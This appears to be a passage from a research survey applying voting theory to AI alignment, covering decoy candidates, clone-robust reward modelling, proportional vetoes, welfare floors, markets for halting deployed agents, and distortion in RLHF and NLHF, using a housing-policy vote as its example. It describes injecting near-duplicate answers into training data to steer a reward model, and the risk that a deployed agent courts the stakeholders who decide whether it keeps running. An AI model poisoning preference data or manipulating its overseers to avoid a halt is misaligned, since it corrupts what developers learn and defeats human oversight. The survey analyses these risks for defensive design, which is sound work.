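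Dutta and colleagues show that ruling out only the withdrawals that benefit the sponsor still leads to dictatorship if the sponsors don't vote and each likes their own option best. If sponsors also vote, as in the housing case, there are exceptions. One example has three candidates and one outsider. If only two candidates stand, the outsider picks the winner. If all three stand, they vote among themselves, two options at a time, in an order that the outsider sets. No candidate ever gains by withdrawing, but few people would accept one voter having so much power in a public decision. The example also assumes that sponsors like their own proposals best, which is not true of A2's sponsor.

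The theorem shows only that every other rule fails for some set of preferences. A decoy cannot change the winner if, whichever policies are submitted, one of them beats every other head to head and the rule elects it. Suppose B beats all the other existing policies when a new one is submitted. Those policies still lose to B, so only B or the new policy can win. With an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences guarantee that such an option exists. A developer who uses such a rule and asks people to choose one number, such as the share of flats to reserve for long-term residents, can therefore accept unlimited proposals without fearing decoys.

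*How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), proves that the chair of a vote cannot make a particular option win by adding others if the winner has to beat every other option head to head. But under that paper's version of the rule, there is no winner when the results form a circle. A usable rule has to choose a winner in that case, which is why adding D works. D does not help A beat B, but it stops B from beating every other option, and ranked pairs then picks A.

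Under plurality, the chair can change the winner by adding options, but Bartholdi and colleagues prove that working out which ones to add is NP-hard, even for a chair who knows every voter's preferences. As with false ballots, this difficulty protects only votes with many options, since a chair with ten options to add or leave out can check all 1,024 combinations.

Sponsors can also change the result by withdrawing a policy. If C's supporters withdraw C from a plurality vote and vote for B instead, B overtakes A and wins by five to four, which they prefer to a win for A. In this case, the tactic elects the policy that a majority prefers to each of the others.

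Brill and Conitzer (2015), in *Strategic Voting and Strategic Candidacy*, studied when strategic behaviour by both candidates and voters leads to the head-to-head winner. They assume single-peaked preferences and a rule that always elects an option with more than half of the first places, such as plurality or instant runoff. The head-to-head winner is certain to win in two situations:

- It stands, and no group of voters could all gain by changing their votes together.
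- Voters are honest, and no group of candidates could all gain by entering or withdrawing together.

If voters act strategically as individuals but not in groups, the result can be worse than if they voted honestly. Three voters with three different favourites might each expect the other two to vote for C, and vote for C as well because a single vote cannot change the result. No group of candidates can fix this if C insists on standing.

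### Near-duplicates in training data

RLHF has the same weakness, because it ranks outputs by their average win rate, much like the Borda count. Suppose labellers compare three answers, X, Y and Z. X wins 60% of its comparisons with Y and 70% of those with Z, while Y wins 85% of its comparisons with Z.

| Answers in the data | X's average win rate | Y's average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X, Y and Z | 65% | 62.5% |
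| X, Y, Z and a copy of Z | 66.7% | 70% |
| The same four, with Z and its copy at half weight | 65% | 62.5% |

The copy adds no information about people's preferences, but it moves Y ahead of X because Y does better than X against Z. This can happen by accident when a language model generates many similar answers, or deliberately when someone who can add prompts or answers to the data wants to change what the model learns.

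*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard way of fitting a reward model does not protect against near-duplicate answers. It proposes giving less weight to answers that resemble others. Each answer becomes a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and its weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other answer in the data.

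In one illustration, the space is a square, and three answers at its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer raises the combined weight of that answer and its copy to 0.42, while the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with these weights, adding a new answer changes the learned rewards by an arbitrarily small amount if the answer is close enough to an existing one. The proof assumes that the data give the true win rate for every pair of answers and that each labeller's reward changes gradually as answers become less similar.

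They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of labeller, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When the researchers added near-duplicates, the topic that the standard method rewarded most changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's rewards stayed roughly the same. The test used a single prompt and artificial labellers, and Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how often duplicates cause trouble in practice. They note that in real data, each answer may appear in only one comparison, far too few to estimate a win rate for every pair.

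The weighted method would probably not stop A2 from changing the winner. Without A2, B leads A by 16.5 weighted wins to 15.5 (each policy is credited with half the comparisons against itself). If A2 is added, and A and A2 each get half the usual weight, A finishes ahead of B by 17.75 to 16.5. The method's guarantee relies on people being almost indifferent between near-copies. A2 would lie close to A because one clause barely changes the text, but all nine voters prefer A to A2. A2 is a perfect clone on the ballots, which is the measure Tideman and Delemazure use, but it is not a near-duplicate in the sense the weighted method needs.

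### Who may propose and who may merge

Organisers can also try to keep decoys off the ballot by requiring each policy to have endorsements from, say, three of the nine stakeholders. C is a sincere proposal but has only two supporters, so this rule excludes it. The decoy A2 can still qualify, because A's four supporters can endorse it to help A, even if they don't like A2 itself. With A, B and A2 on the ballot, A wins the Borda count by 13 points to 10.

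Allowing each person only one endorsement works better. A's four supporters could then get only one policy onto the ballot, because two would need six endorsements. In a large vote, this limits decoys but doesn't eliminate them. If a policy needs endorsements from 5% of voters, a well-organised camp with 40% can enter eight. The rule also makes it harder to propose a compromise that many people like but few like best. The requirement of 100,000 signatures in Frazier's scheme for federal contracts would stop a lone attacker, but not an organisation that can collect that many twice.

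Moderators who merge near-duplicates can change the winner themselves. Suppose a moderator sees that B and E differ in only one clause and combines them into a policy that keeps the ban on fees. C's two supporters rank this policy below A, so A beats it by six votes to three. The Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs all elect A, although B would have won under each of them if the moderator had removed E instead.

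Whoever sets the order of votes may have just as much power. Suppose D is on the ballot and the stakeholders hold a series of majority votes, with the winner of each facing the next policy. C loses to everything, so only the order of the other three matters:

| First vote | Next opponent | Final winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | D | D |
| B against D | A | A |
| A against D | B | B |

Dutta and colleagues show that when candidates also choose strategically whether to enter such a series, a candidate can win even when every voter prefers the same other candidate.

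Some simple safeguards would limit this power. Organisers could draw the order of votes by lot after proposals close, and merge two policies only if both sponsors agree to the final text. With a clone-independent voting rule, they could also leave exact clones on the ballot without distorting the result. Leaving clones in is practical with a handful of housing policies, but nobody could rank all 1,127 statements in Collective Constitutional AI, so somebody still has to decide what to leave out of a vote that large.

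## Keeping unethical policies from being adopted

Organisers who shorten a long list of proposals could also remove harmful ones. A strategyproof voting rule can still choose a harmful policy if enough voters sincerely prefer it. Suppose the housing vote offers only B and A2, the version of policy A that puts disabled applicants last, and five of the nine stakeholders sincerely prefer A2. Majority vote is strategyproof here, so everyone has reason to vote honestly, and A2 wins by five votes to four.

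### Why a vote cannot set all its own limits

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, uses "manipulation" for any action that changes society's combined values so that the result suits the person acting. Misreporting is only one example. Others fall under the three decisions that every such system requires:

- Who counts. A designer can give votes only to allies, and violence can keep rivals away from the polls.
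- How to find out what people value. A designer can ask loaded questions, and propaganda or forced assimilation can change the values themselves.
- How to combine the answers. Gerrymandering, which means drawing voting districts to favour one side, is a familiar case.

In Baum's most extreme example, somebody kills everyone who holds rival values. An AI system built to follow the values of all living people would then follow the killer's.

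But manipulation in this sense can be good. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage changed who counted. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. Baum argues that this standard cannot come from society's combined values, because it helps to determine what those values are. For example, a group's values are included in the total only if excluding the group is wrong by that standard.

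Suppose the operator restricts the housing vote to people who have paid its fee, and only C's two supporters have paid. C wins, and those two voters would probably approve of the restriction. If all nine people vote, seven would probably reject it. Each group would probably support the rule that produced it, so asking the voters cannot settle who should be allowed to vote.

The circularity argument is weaker when different electorates agree. Almost any group of people, under almost any voting rule, would forbid killing voters to change a result. A designer could rely on that agreement without first deciding exactly who counts. This reply goes beyond Baum's paper, and the designer must still judge which electorates to consider, but that is less contentious than choosing a single one. Circularity is most serious where the answer depends on the electorate chosen at the start, as it does with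 the fee.

Baum suggests three tests for whether a manipulation is good or bad. The first is whether an existing vote or the laws it produced support it. The second is whether it improves the choice of who counts, or how the system measures and combines values. The third is whether it is good according to an ethical theory that does not depend on anyone's vote. The tests can give different results. If only living adults count, killing voters is neutral under the second test, because the dead no longer have values to include. Under a dictatorship, no democratic law forbids it either, so it is bad only under the third test.

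### Letting the voters decide anyway

Someone who wants voters to decide could start from the first test and hold an earlier vote on the limits. One vote can restrict a later one without circularity. But the earlier vote also needs rules about who takes part, and tracing those rules back far enough leads to a decision that no vote authorised.

Stakeholders can also use a vote on limits to remove a rival policy. Suppose A would win the final housing vote, which uses plurality, but the stakeholders first vote on whether to forbid policies that favour long-term residents. C's two supporters prefer B to A, so they can join B's three supporters in calling A unfair to newcomers and banning it by five votes to four. B then beats C by seven to two. Holding the vote on limits before anyone has proposed a policy would help, but only partly, because long-term residents already know which kinds of policy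 will suit them.

Requiring six of the nine votes to forbid a policy would stop this, since only five people want to forbid A. However, it would also protect a policy that seriously harms two stakeholders and pleases the other seven. Requiring six votes to adopt a policy lets any four voters block it, but still doesn't protect a minority of one or two. It also lets four people who benefit from an existing harmful policy prevent its repeal.

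Deliberation might do more for very small groups. A2's supporters could change their minds after hearing from disabled applicants, and Baum considers such persuasion a normal part of democracy. But propaganda also changes minds, and it favours people with money or political control. Whoever runs the discussion must decide which speakers and claims to admit, and that decision requires some of the standard the discussion was supposed to produce.

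None of this shows that a vote is worse than an ethical theory chosen by the designers. Baum points out that designers can also pick a theory out of self-interest, and that someone might manipulate a system that promotes happiness by changing how much happiness people or animals can feel. One of Baum's suggestions is a hybrid that follows the vote unless doing so would significantly reduce total wellbeing.

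### A list of forbidden policies

The simplest hybrid is a fixed list of things that no policy may do. The list gives voters no new reason to lie if the organisers write it before the vote and the ballots cannot change it. It may also remove an existing reason to lie, because if the list forbids C, only A and B remain, and majority vote between them is strategyproof.

Whoever writes the list has great power. Baum warns that designers can survey several ethically defensible options and pick whichever gives the result they want. An operator who favours B could forbid ranking applicants by length of residence because it disadvantages recent immigrants. The reason is plausible, but the ban also eliminates B's main rival. Taking the list from existing law would limit the operator's freedom, provided that the law is decent and covers the case. A developer who writes the list alone has the same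 freedom as the operator.

Proposers can also word a policy to get past the list. Suppose the list bans any policy that ranks applicants by payment. Policy D counts the fee as extra years of residence and ranks applicants only by years of residence, so it complies with the ban's wording but defeats its purpose.

A better entry would specify an effect, namely that two applicants who differ only in whether they paid must receive the same rank. This excludes both C and D, and the operator can test it with pairs of sample applications. But a proposer could get around it by favouring people who hold an account at a particular bank, since paying the operator would then not affect rank directly. An entry forbidding everything that helps wealthy applicants would exclude this policy too, but it might also exclude A if long-term residents are richer on average. Broader entries are harder to avoid,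 but they leave the decision about which policies to exclude to whoever interprets them.

Testing also has limits when the policy is a trained model instead of a readable text. If the fee matters in 1% of cases, 100 random pairs will miss it 37% of the time and 300 will miss it 5% of the time. More tests easily solve that problem, but they help much less against a proposer who makes the fee matter only under a rare combination of circumstances that testers are unlikely to try.

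### Vetoes that match a group's size

Instead of trusting someone to write a list, organisers can let groups of voters block policies. The economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto core in 1981. With n voters and m options, a group of t voters may block

⌈mt/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. In other words, a group can block a set of options if the set's share of the list is smaller than the group's share of the voters.

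A group can rule out option X if it has enough blocks to leave only options that all its members prefer to X. The core is the set of options that no group can rule out, and Moulin proved that it always contains at least one option.

In the housing vote, a group needs at least four members to block one policy and seven to block two. A's four supporters all rank C last, so they can block it on their own. Only C's two supporters rank A last, and they are too few to block it. Nobody ranks B last. A group of seven could block A or B if all its members preferred the other, but only five voters prefer B to A and four prefer A to B, so the core is A and B.

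The number of blocks depends on the length of the list, which anyone allowed to submit policies can change. Suppose C's two backers submit near-copies of C. They rank all versions of C first, then B, then A. The other seven voters rank every version of C below A and B, and all nine agree on which version is best.

| Versions of C | Options in all | Blocks for the other seven | Blocks for C's two backers | Core |
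| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | A and B |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | B |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 1 | B |
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 1 | B and the best version of C |
| 8 | 10 | 7 | 2 | The best version of C |

With three versions of C on the list, its two backers gain a block and use it to remove A. With six versions, the other seven voters can still block all six. With seven, C makes up seven ninths of the list, the same as its opponents' share of the voters, so they can no longer block them all and C's best version survives. With eight, C's backers can remove both A and B, leaving only the policy that seven of the nine voters like least.

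Limiting proposals and grouping clones would help here as they do against decoys, but they have the same weaknesses. Another solution is to measure vetoes over the whole space of possible policies, so that the number of proposals doesn't matter.

Even without extra proposals, the core excludes C only if enough voters are honest. If all four of A's supporters falsely rank B last, they can block B, and only A remains. If B's supporters respond by falsely ranking A last, they and C's supporters can block A. Only C then remains, as happened when both camps lied under the Borda count.

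Proportional vetoes also do little for very small minorities. A single disabled stakeholder among nine cannot block anything until the list has ten options, and can then block only one. Voters may also veto an option they dislike for reasons unrelated to ethics. C's backers, for example, vetoed A to improve C's chances.

### Welfare floors

A welfare floor limits how much the chosen policy may harm any participant, so it protects even a minority of one. Wojtowicz and colleagues include floors in a method they call harm-bounded alignment, which finds the model behaviour with the highest average benefit among those that keep every participant at or above their floor. Each participant's benefit is linear in the model's impact vector, so each floor is a linear constraint on that vector.

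Suppose the question is whether wheelchair users should have priority for step-free flats, but the one wheelchair user has only 4 points at stake instead of 9. Compared with a coin toss, a decision against priority means this person loses 4 points and the other eight people gain 1 point each. Without a floor, a system that decides this question many times will decide against priority every time.

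| Floor | How often the system says no | Wheelchair user | Each of the others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | −4 | 1 | 4 |
| −2 | 75% | −2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −1 | 62.5% | −1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A binding floor has the same effect as giving the person it protects more weight. In this example the wheelchair user counts twice. Their 4 points, doubled, equal the 8 points at stake for the others, so the two answers are equally good and the floor determines the mix. The extra weight, here 1, is also the amount by which the total falls for each point the floor rises. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, each further point added to the floor lowers the total by at least as much as the point before it.

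A floor of zero is always achievable, since a coin toss gives everyone zero benefit. The developer can also set each person's floor at a small share of the most that person could gain or lose. Or the developer can make the lowest benefit as high as possible, then choose the policy with the highest total benefit among those that achieve it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on their chatbot data. Nobody fell below the floor, and average benefit declined as the floor rose. They plot this decline without giving figures, but their other results imply an upper limit on the loss for one kind of floor. If each person's floor is what they would get under random dictatorship, then random dictatorship itself satisfies all the floors, and the harm-bounded policy must do at least as well. Random dictatorship lost 15.7% of the best total on the kidney data, 26.0% on the chatbot data, 31.0% on the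 food data and 41.8% on the Moral Machine data. These floors can therefore reduce the total by no more than those percentages, though higher floors might reduce it further.

Most of the downside of the floors on the chatbot data came from a few people whose floors were binding, and everyone else would have benefited if those people had not taken part. This gives the majority a reason to keep them out of the vote, which is one of the manipulations Baum describes. A floor also protects only the people the developer counts, so housing applicants who are not among the nine stakeholders have none.

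The housing example suggests that a participant can exploit a floor by exaggerating harm, though Wojtowicz and colleagues prove nothing about honesty under floors. Suppose nobody may claim to have more than 6 points at stake. Without a floor, the wheelchair user gains nothing by claiming 6 instead of 4, because the others still have 8 between them. With a floor of −1, the same false claim reduces the share of refusals from 62.5% to 58.3% and the wheelchair user's true loss from 1 to 0.67.

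Setting the floor at a percentage of each person's own best result removes this incentive, because multiplying all of someone's claims by the same number no longer affects whether the floor is met. But people could still hide their gains. Suppose the system also has to decide whether to answer applications faster, and nobody may lose more than 5% of their best possible result. Faster answers would give the wheelchair user 4 points and the others 1 each.

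- If the wheelchair user is honest, the system says no to priority and yes to faster answers. The gain of 4 cancels the loss of 4, so the floor isn't binding.
- If the wheelchair user claims not to care about faster answers, the loss on priority seems to have no compensation. The system now refuses priority only 52.5% of the time and still answers faster for the others' sake. The wheelchair user truly gains 3.8 points, while each of the others gets 1.05 instead of 2.

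A developer could require evidence of harm that doesn't depend on the participant's own report, such as how long people in similar circumstances wait for a flat. Such evidence is easier to get for a housing system than for a chatbot. Requiring it would also help with another weakness of the method, which counts every unwelcome result as harm. A stakeholder who strongly objects to having disabled neighbours, for example, could have a binding floor, which would give that objection extra weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the floors has considerable power, and leave open who that should be.

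### Paying to start or stop an agent

Lists, vetoes and floors all restrict which policy can win. A system may also turn out to be harmful after it goes into use. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose that stakeholders should regularly decide whether a deployed AI agent may keep running, by contributing to an authorisation market or a halt market. Each round works like this:

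1. An outside body certifies whether the agent is safe to run and sets a ceiling on its computing power. No contribution can change either decision.
2. Each verified stakeholder receives a limited amount of a special currency and can spend it on authorising or halting the agent.
3. For each side, the system adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. This formula comes from quadratic funding, a method of financing public projects that rewards a large number of contributors.
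4. The agent may start if it is certified as safe, its support reaches a minimum and that support exceeds the opposition by a set margin. A smaller margin is enough for it to continue.
5. If authorised, the agent gets a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. Greater net support buys more, up to the ceiling. The hardware checks the licence and stops the agent when it runs out or expires.

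In an example from the paper, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one objector contributes 36. The objector contributes more than the supporters combined, but support is (5 × 2)² = 100 and opposition is 6² = 36, so the agent can run if the required margin is at most 64.

If the agent runs, the system spends the contributions. Otherwise, it refunds them and pays early contributors a bonus. The company running the agent also posts a bond, which goes to objectors the agent harmed, provided the finding of harm survives a challenge.

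Chandra and colleagues prove that once people have decided how much to contribute and when, they do best by contributing to the side they truly favour. This always holds for people the agent would harm, and it holds for people the agent would benefit if the agent is worth at least as much to them as their contribution plus the refund bonus. The result is much weaker than strategyproofness because it does not show that people will contribute an amount that reflects what the agent is worth to them.

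Chandra and colleagues' main theorem is that, in a suitably chosen equilibrium, the agent runs exactly when its supporters' full willingness to contribute meets the minimum and exceeds the objectors' by the margin, with both sides measured by the quadratic formula. They assume that everyone knows everyone else's values and that people are willing to contribute up to their true value, less the bonus. The second assumption comes from earlier work on crowdfunding.

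Under the payment rules, the system spends objectors' contributions too if the agent runs, but the proof assumes that objectors who cannot stop the agent lose nothing by contributing as much as they are willing to. In the example above, the objector would do better to keep the 36 units, or to contribute a token amount to stay eligible for compensation. The contributions that the proof relies on are therefore not an equilibrium, so the theorem needs either a different proof or different payment rules.

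The quadratic formula is also very vulnerable to collusion. If k people each contribute an equal share of a fixed sum, the sum counts k times, so colluders can increase their support just by spreading the money over more people. Suppose the nine housing stakeholders decide whether an agent that follows policy C may run:

| | Support for C | Opposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C's two backers contribute 10 each, and seven objectors contribute 1 each | 40 | 49 |
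| C's backers get two objectors to switch sides, and the four contribute 5 each | 80 | 25 |

C's side spends 20 units in both cases. The two recruits are real, verified people, so identity checks cannot stop them. Even if the currency isn't transferable, C's backers can pay objectors in ordinary money to spend their units on C's side. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents false identities and collusion, and their proofs do not cover payments between participants.

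C's backers don't need to collude if they have more to spend. If they each contributed 13 units, their support would rise to 52, against an opposition of 49. The formula reduces the influence of wealth but doesn't eliminate it, so the initial distribution of the currency matters a great deal.

Chandra and colleagues restrict the proposal to agents that have reversible effects, an identifiable group of stakeholders, and results that someone can check. They rate public services such as benefits a medium fit, and a housing system probably belongs in that category. They want a halt to trigger a pause and review rather than an immediate shutdown, because people could misuse the halt market too.

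They say the main unsolved problem is that the agent itself could manipulate the stakeholders. A housing agent could, for example, give quick and friendly service to the people whose contributions decide whether it keeps running. Basing compensation on verified harm instead of the agent's popularity reduces this danger, but requires a trusted body to judge what counts as harm.

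## Which fairness guarantees survive strategic voting

Lists, vetoes and floors protect people from the worst policies. Stronger fairness guarantees also limit how much better a rejected policy can be than the chosen one, or give each group a minimum share of influence. Researchers have proved several such guarantees for methods that train AI systems, but most of the proofs assume that people report their preferences honestly. Some common methods fail to meet basic guarantees even when everyone is honest.

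### When everyone agrees and the model does not

An unrestricted reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, so it never puts an output below one that everybody likes less. Real reward models also have to score outputs that no labeller has seen, so they calculate each score from the output's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of the features.

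Suppose the nine housing stakeholders compare policies K, L and M. The first feature measures priority for long-term residents and the second measures help for people in need. Six stakeholders give both features a weight of 1. The other three give the first a weight of −1 and the second a weight of 0.

| Policy | Features | Benefit to each of the six | Benefit to each of the three | Fitted score |
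| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| L | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| M | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N, which nobody has compared | (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | −0.47 |

The labellers split six to three on each of the three pairs. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore spaces K, L and M evenly, which requires weights of 0.47 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The model then scores N below M, although all nine stakeholders prefer N to M.

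Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen even if every labeller has compared the two policies directly. They add a near-copy of each policy. Comparing a policy with its near-copy hardly affects the fit, so the larger disagreements still determine the weights. Under mild conditions, the theorem covers Bradley-Terry and every other method that minimises a convex penalty for disagreeing with labellers. These methods also fail majority consistency, which requires the model to reproduce any ranking that some set of weights can produce and that a majority agrees with on every pair.

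A more flexible model does not solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that unanimity can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer. The model's weights have limited capacity, and comparisons that are more common, or between policies that differ more, have more influence over them. If the differences between compared policies are equally large and spread evenly across all directions, a linear model respects unanimity under some further assumptions, though it can still violate majority consistency. Both papers rely on constructed cases, so they don't show how often real reward models make this mistake.

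Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both requirements. It counts how many head-to-head votes each policy wins, then fills a ranking from the top. Each place goes to the policy with the most wins among those that some weighted sum of the features could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. Voting honestly is still not always the best strategy. If the features allow every ranking of three policies, any of the three can win and no voter is a dictator, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

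### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much welfare training methods lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method achieves. Each user's benefit from an answer is between 0 and 1, and each user chooses between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model, where β measures how consistently people choose. With β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

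If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10, and more users do not reduce it.

To see why, let β be 5. A fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the fifth who value it choose it almost every time and the rest are nearly indifferent. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly. The data look like coin tosses, so no method can find the special answer, even though its average benefit is 2.5 times that of any other.

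Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible distortion. Instead of scoring answers, it looks for a lottery over answers that no other permitted lottery beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF can do much worse, because developers usually limit how far training may move a model from its original behaviour. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers:

| | Value to 9,998 users | Value to 2 users | How often it beats Z |
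| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.1 | 0 | 0.022% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.025% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | – |

If almost all the comparisons involve Z, RLHF scores Y slightly above X. This does no harm if the model can answer Z. But if the original model almost never produced Z, the limit leaves only X and Y, and RLHF picks Y, which is worth 500 times less than X on average. NLHF avoids this because it compares X and Y with each other and with every other lottery inside the limit.

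These bounds assume honest comparisons, but under NLHF voters can gain by lying. In the housing vote, with firm answers and no limit on how far the model may move, NLHF adopts B because B beats both other policies. If A's four supporters all falsely put B last, C beats B, B beats A and A beats C. NLHF then chooses A with probability 3/9, B with probability 5/9 and C with probability 1/9. At the usual values (10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C), this raises each supporter's expected benefit from 6 to 6.67. A single voter can also gain by lying. If three of the four had sincerely ranked B last, the fourth would get 5.71 by being honest and 6.67 by ranking B last too.

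A method can also do well on average but badly for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that achieves the same bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The method does this by giving different groups different lotteries, so it suits a chatbot better than a housing system that needs one rule for everybody.

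### Measuring preferences over every possible policy

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) models the system's environment as a Markov decision process instead of using a fixed list of options. The process specifies the possible situations, the actions available, and how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. The stakeholders agree on all this but reward different results.

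Each policy then corresponds to a list of numbers giving the share of time the system spends in each situation taking each action. These lists fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A stakeholder's benefit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list.

If the group chooses a policy by adding up everyone's rewards, a stakeholder who doubles all their rewards can change the choice, even though their own favourite policy stays the same. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use only the order in which each stakeholder ranks policies. Because the polytope contains infinitely many policies, they measure a policy's rank by the share of the polytope's volume that the stakeholder likes no better than that policy.

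In the simplest housing version, the only situation is a vacant flat, which the system can allocate by length of residence (A), need (B) or payment (C). A policy gives each criterion a share, and the shares add up to 100%, so the possible policies fill a triangle with A, B and C at the corners. Everyone values their favourite corner at 10, their second choice at 6 and their last at 0. Supporters of A and C, who all rank B second, prefer pure B to 60% of the policies in the triangle, and supporters of B prefer it to all the others.

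This turns several familiar rules into rules for whole policies.

- The proportional veto core lets a group with a given share of the voters block that share of the polytope. C's two supporters could not block anything in the three-option vote. Here they can block A, and any mixture of A and B with less than 61% B. Pure B is in the core.
- Quantile fairness judges a policy by the person who ranks it lowest. A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone likes it at least as much as a share q of all policies. Pure B scores 60%, the highest possible in this example.
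- The Borda count adds up everyone's percentages. It chooses 75% B and 25% A, with a total of 6.7 against 6.6 for pure B.

The veto core always contains a policy if we allow an arbitrarily small error. The method finds one by having each stakeholder in turn remove an equal share of the polytope, starting with the policies they like least, and then choosing the remaining policy with the highest total reward.

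Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a quantile fairness of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many stakeholders there are. The proof uses the polytope's centre of gravity. Branko Grünbaum showed that any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, and each person's preferences define one such cut. With one situation and three actions, the guarantee is 4/9, or about 44%, and the centre of the housing triangle scores 47%.

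No method can guarantee more than this bound, but the example in the proof needs a correction. It gives each stakeholder a different favourite action, and with three actions, an even split then scores 5/9 for everyone, which is above the bound. The proof works if each stakeholder instead objects to a different action.

Other rules are hard to compute. Finding the policy that is the favourite of the most stakeholders is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is guaranteed to be the favourite of nearly as many. Finding the policy that the most people rank above a share α of the others is NP-hard if α is more than 7/8, but easy if α is at most 1/e, because some policy then meets this condition for everybody. It is not known whether maximising the Borda total is hard, but a policy with a quantile score of q gets at least a share q of the highest possible Borda total.

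Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation where a system can inspect one of five warehouses at a time to prevent incidents. The simulation had 243 situations and six actions, and computing each rule took less than ten minutes. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone benefits equally.

| Rule | Inequality, five stakeholders with one warehouse each | Inequality, ten stakeholders with random sets of warehouses |
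| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Highest quantile score | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The set-up favours the last two rules. It multiplied each stakeholder's penalties by a random factor, which the first two rules take into account, and then measured inequality after rescaling everyone's benefits to run from 0 to 1. This is reasonable if the factors don't reflect real differences in harm. But if an incident harms one stakeholder ten times as much as another, a rule that ignores the difference is less fair than the inequality measure suggests.

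### No list to flood, but a description to write

In the earlier veto example, C's backers won by submitting eight versions of C. They could not do this here, because nobody submits policies. The polytope already contains every policy the system could follow, and listing one twice does not change the polytope's volume.

The volumes do depend on how the designer describes the actions. Suppose the designer lists payment by card and payment by bank transfer as separate actions, although nobody cares which is used. The triangle becomes a pyramid in which policies that favour fee payers take up a larger share of the space. C's supporters now prefer pure B to only 36% of policies, while the figure for A's supporters rises to 84%. The policy with the highest quantile score changes from pure B to a mixture that allocates 27% of the flats by payment. The designer can therefore have much of the effect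 that a flood of proposals would have had, possibly by accident.

Quantile fairness also assumes that people report their preferences honestly. With the original three actions, if one supporter of A claims to value B at 5 instead of 6, pure B appears to score only 50% for that person. The rule compensates by allocating 4.7% of the flats under A, which raises the liar's true benefit from 6 to 6.19. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that no reasonable rule in their setting is strategyproof. They expect manipulation to be difficult in practice if the system infers people's rewards from their behaviour, because a manipulator would have to act in a way that teaches the system the specific false preferences that benefit them, but this difficulty disappears when stakeholders state their preferences directly.

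### Fair consensus statements

A group can also use a language model to write its policy from scratch. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) builds fairness into the writing process. A language model prompted with a stakeholder's opinion represents that person. At each step, a reference model proposes a few next words or word fragments, which produces a tree of complete statements. The method measures a stakeholder's benefit from a statement by the probability that their model assigns to it.

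When a group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson search for the one that gives the least satisfied person the greatest benefit. In a small example, one person wants solar power and the other wants nuclear power. A statement that supports a diverse energy portfolio gives them benefits of 0.56 and 0.63 respectively, while one that prioritises solar gives them 0.49 and 0.14. The first statement is better by this measure because its lowest benefit is 0.56, compared with 0.14 for the second. In their experiments, this search produced statements that suited the least satisfied person better than those from other methods, including the Habermas Machine, which writes complete statements and then holds a vote on them.

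If the statement may be chosen at random, it is drawn from the lottery that maximises the product of everyone's expected benefits. This lottery is in the core, which means that no group can do better with its own share of the probability. For example, if a third of the stakeholders could choose the statement a third of the time, and nobody got anything the rest of the time, no member of that group could do better than under the lottery without another member doing worse.

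The proof applies to the benefits that the models calculate. Longer statements tend to have lower probabilities, so these numbers only partly measure approval. The reference model determines which statements appear in the tree, and stakeholders can deliberately misrepresent their opinions.

In the housing vote, for example, maximising the product of the nine benefits selects B with certainty. If one of A's supporters claims to value B at 3 when the true value is 6, the lottery gives A a 14% chance and B an 86% chance. That supporter's true expected benefit rises from 6 to 6.56.

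### Two conflicts with honesty

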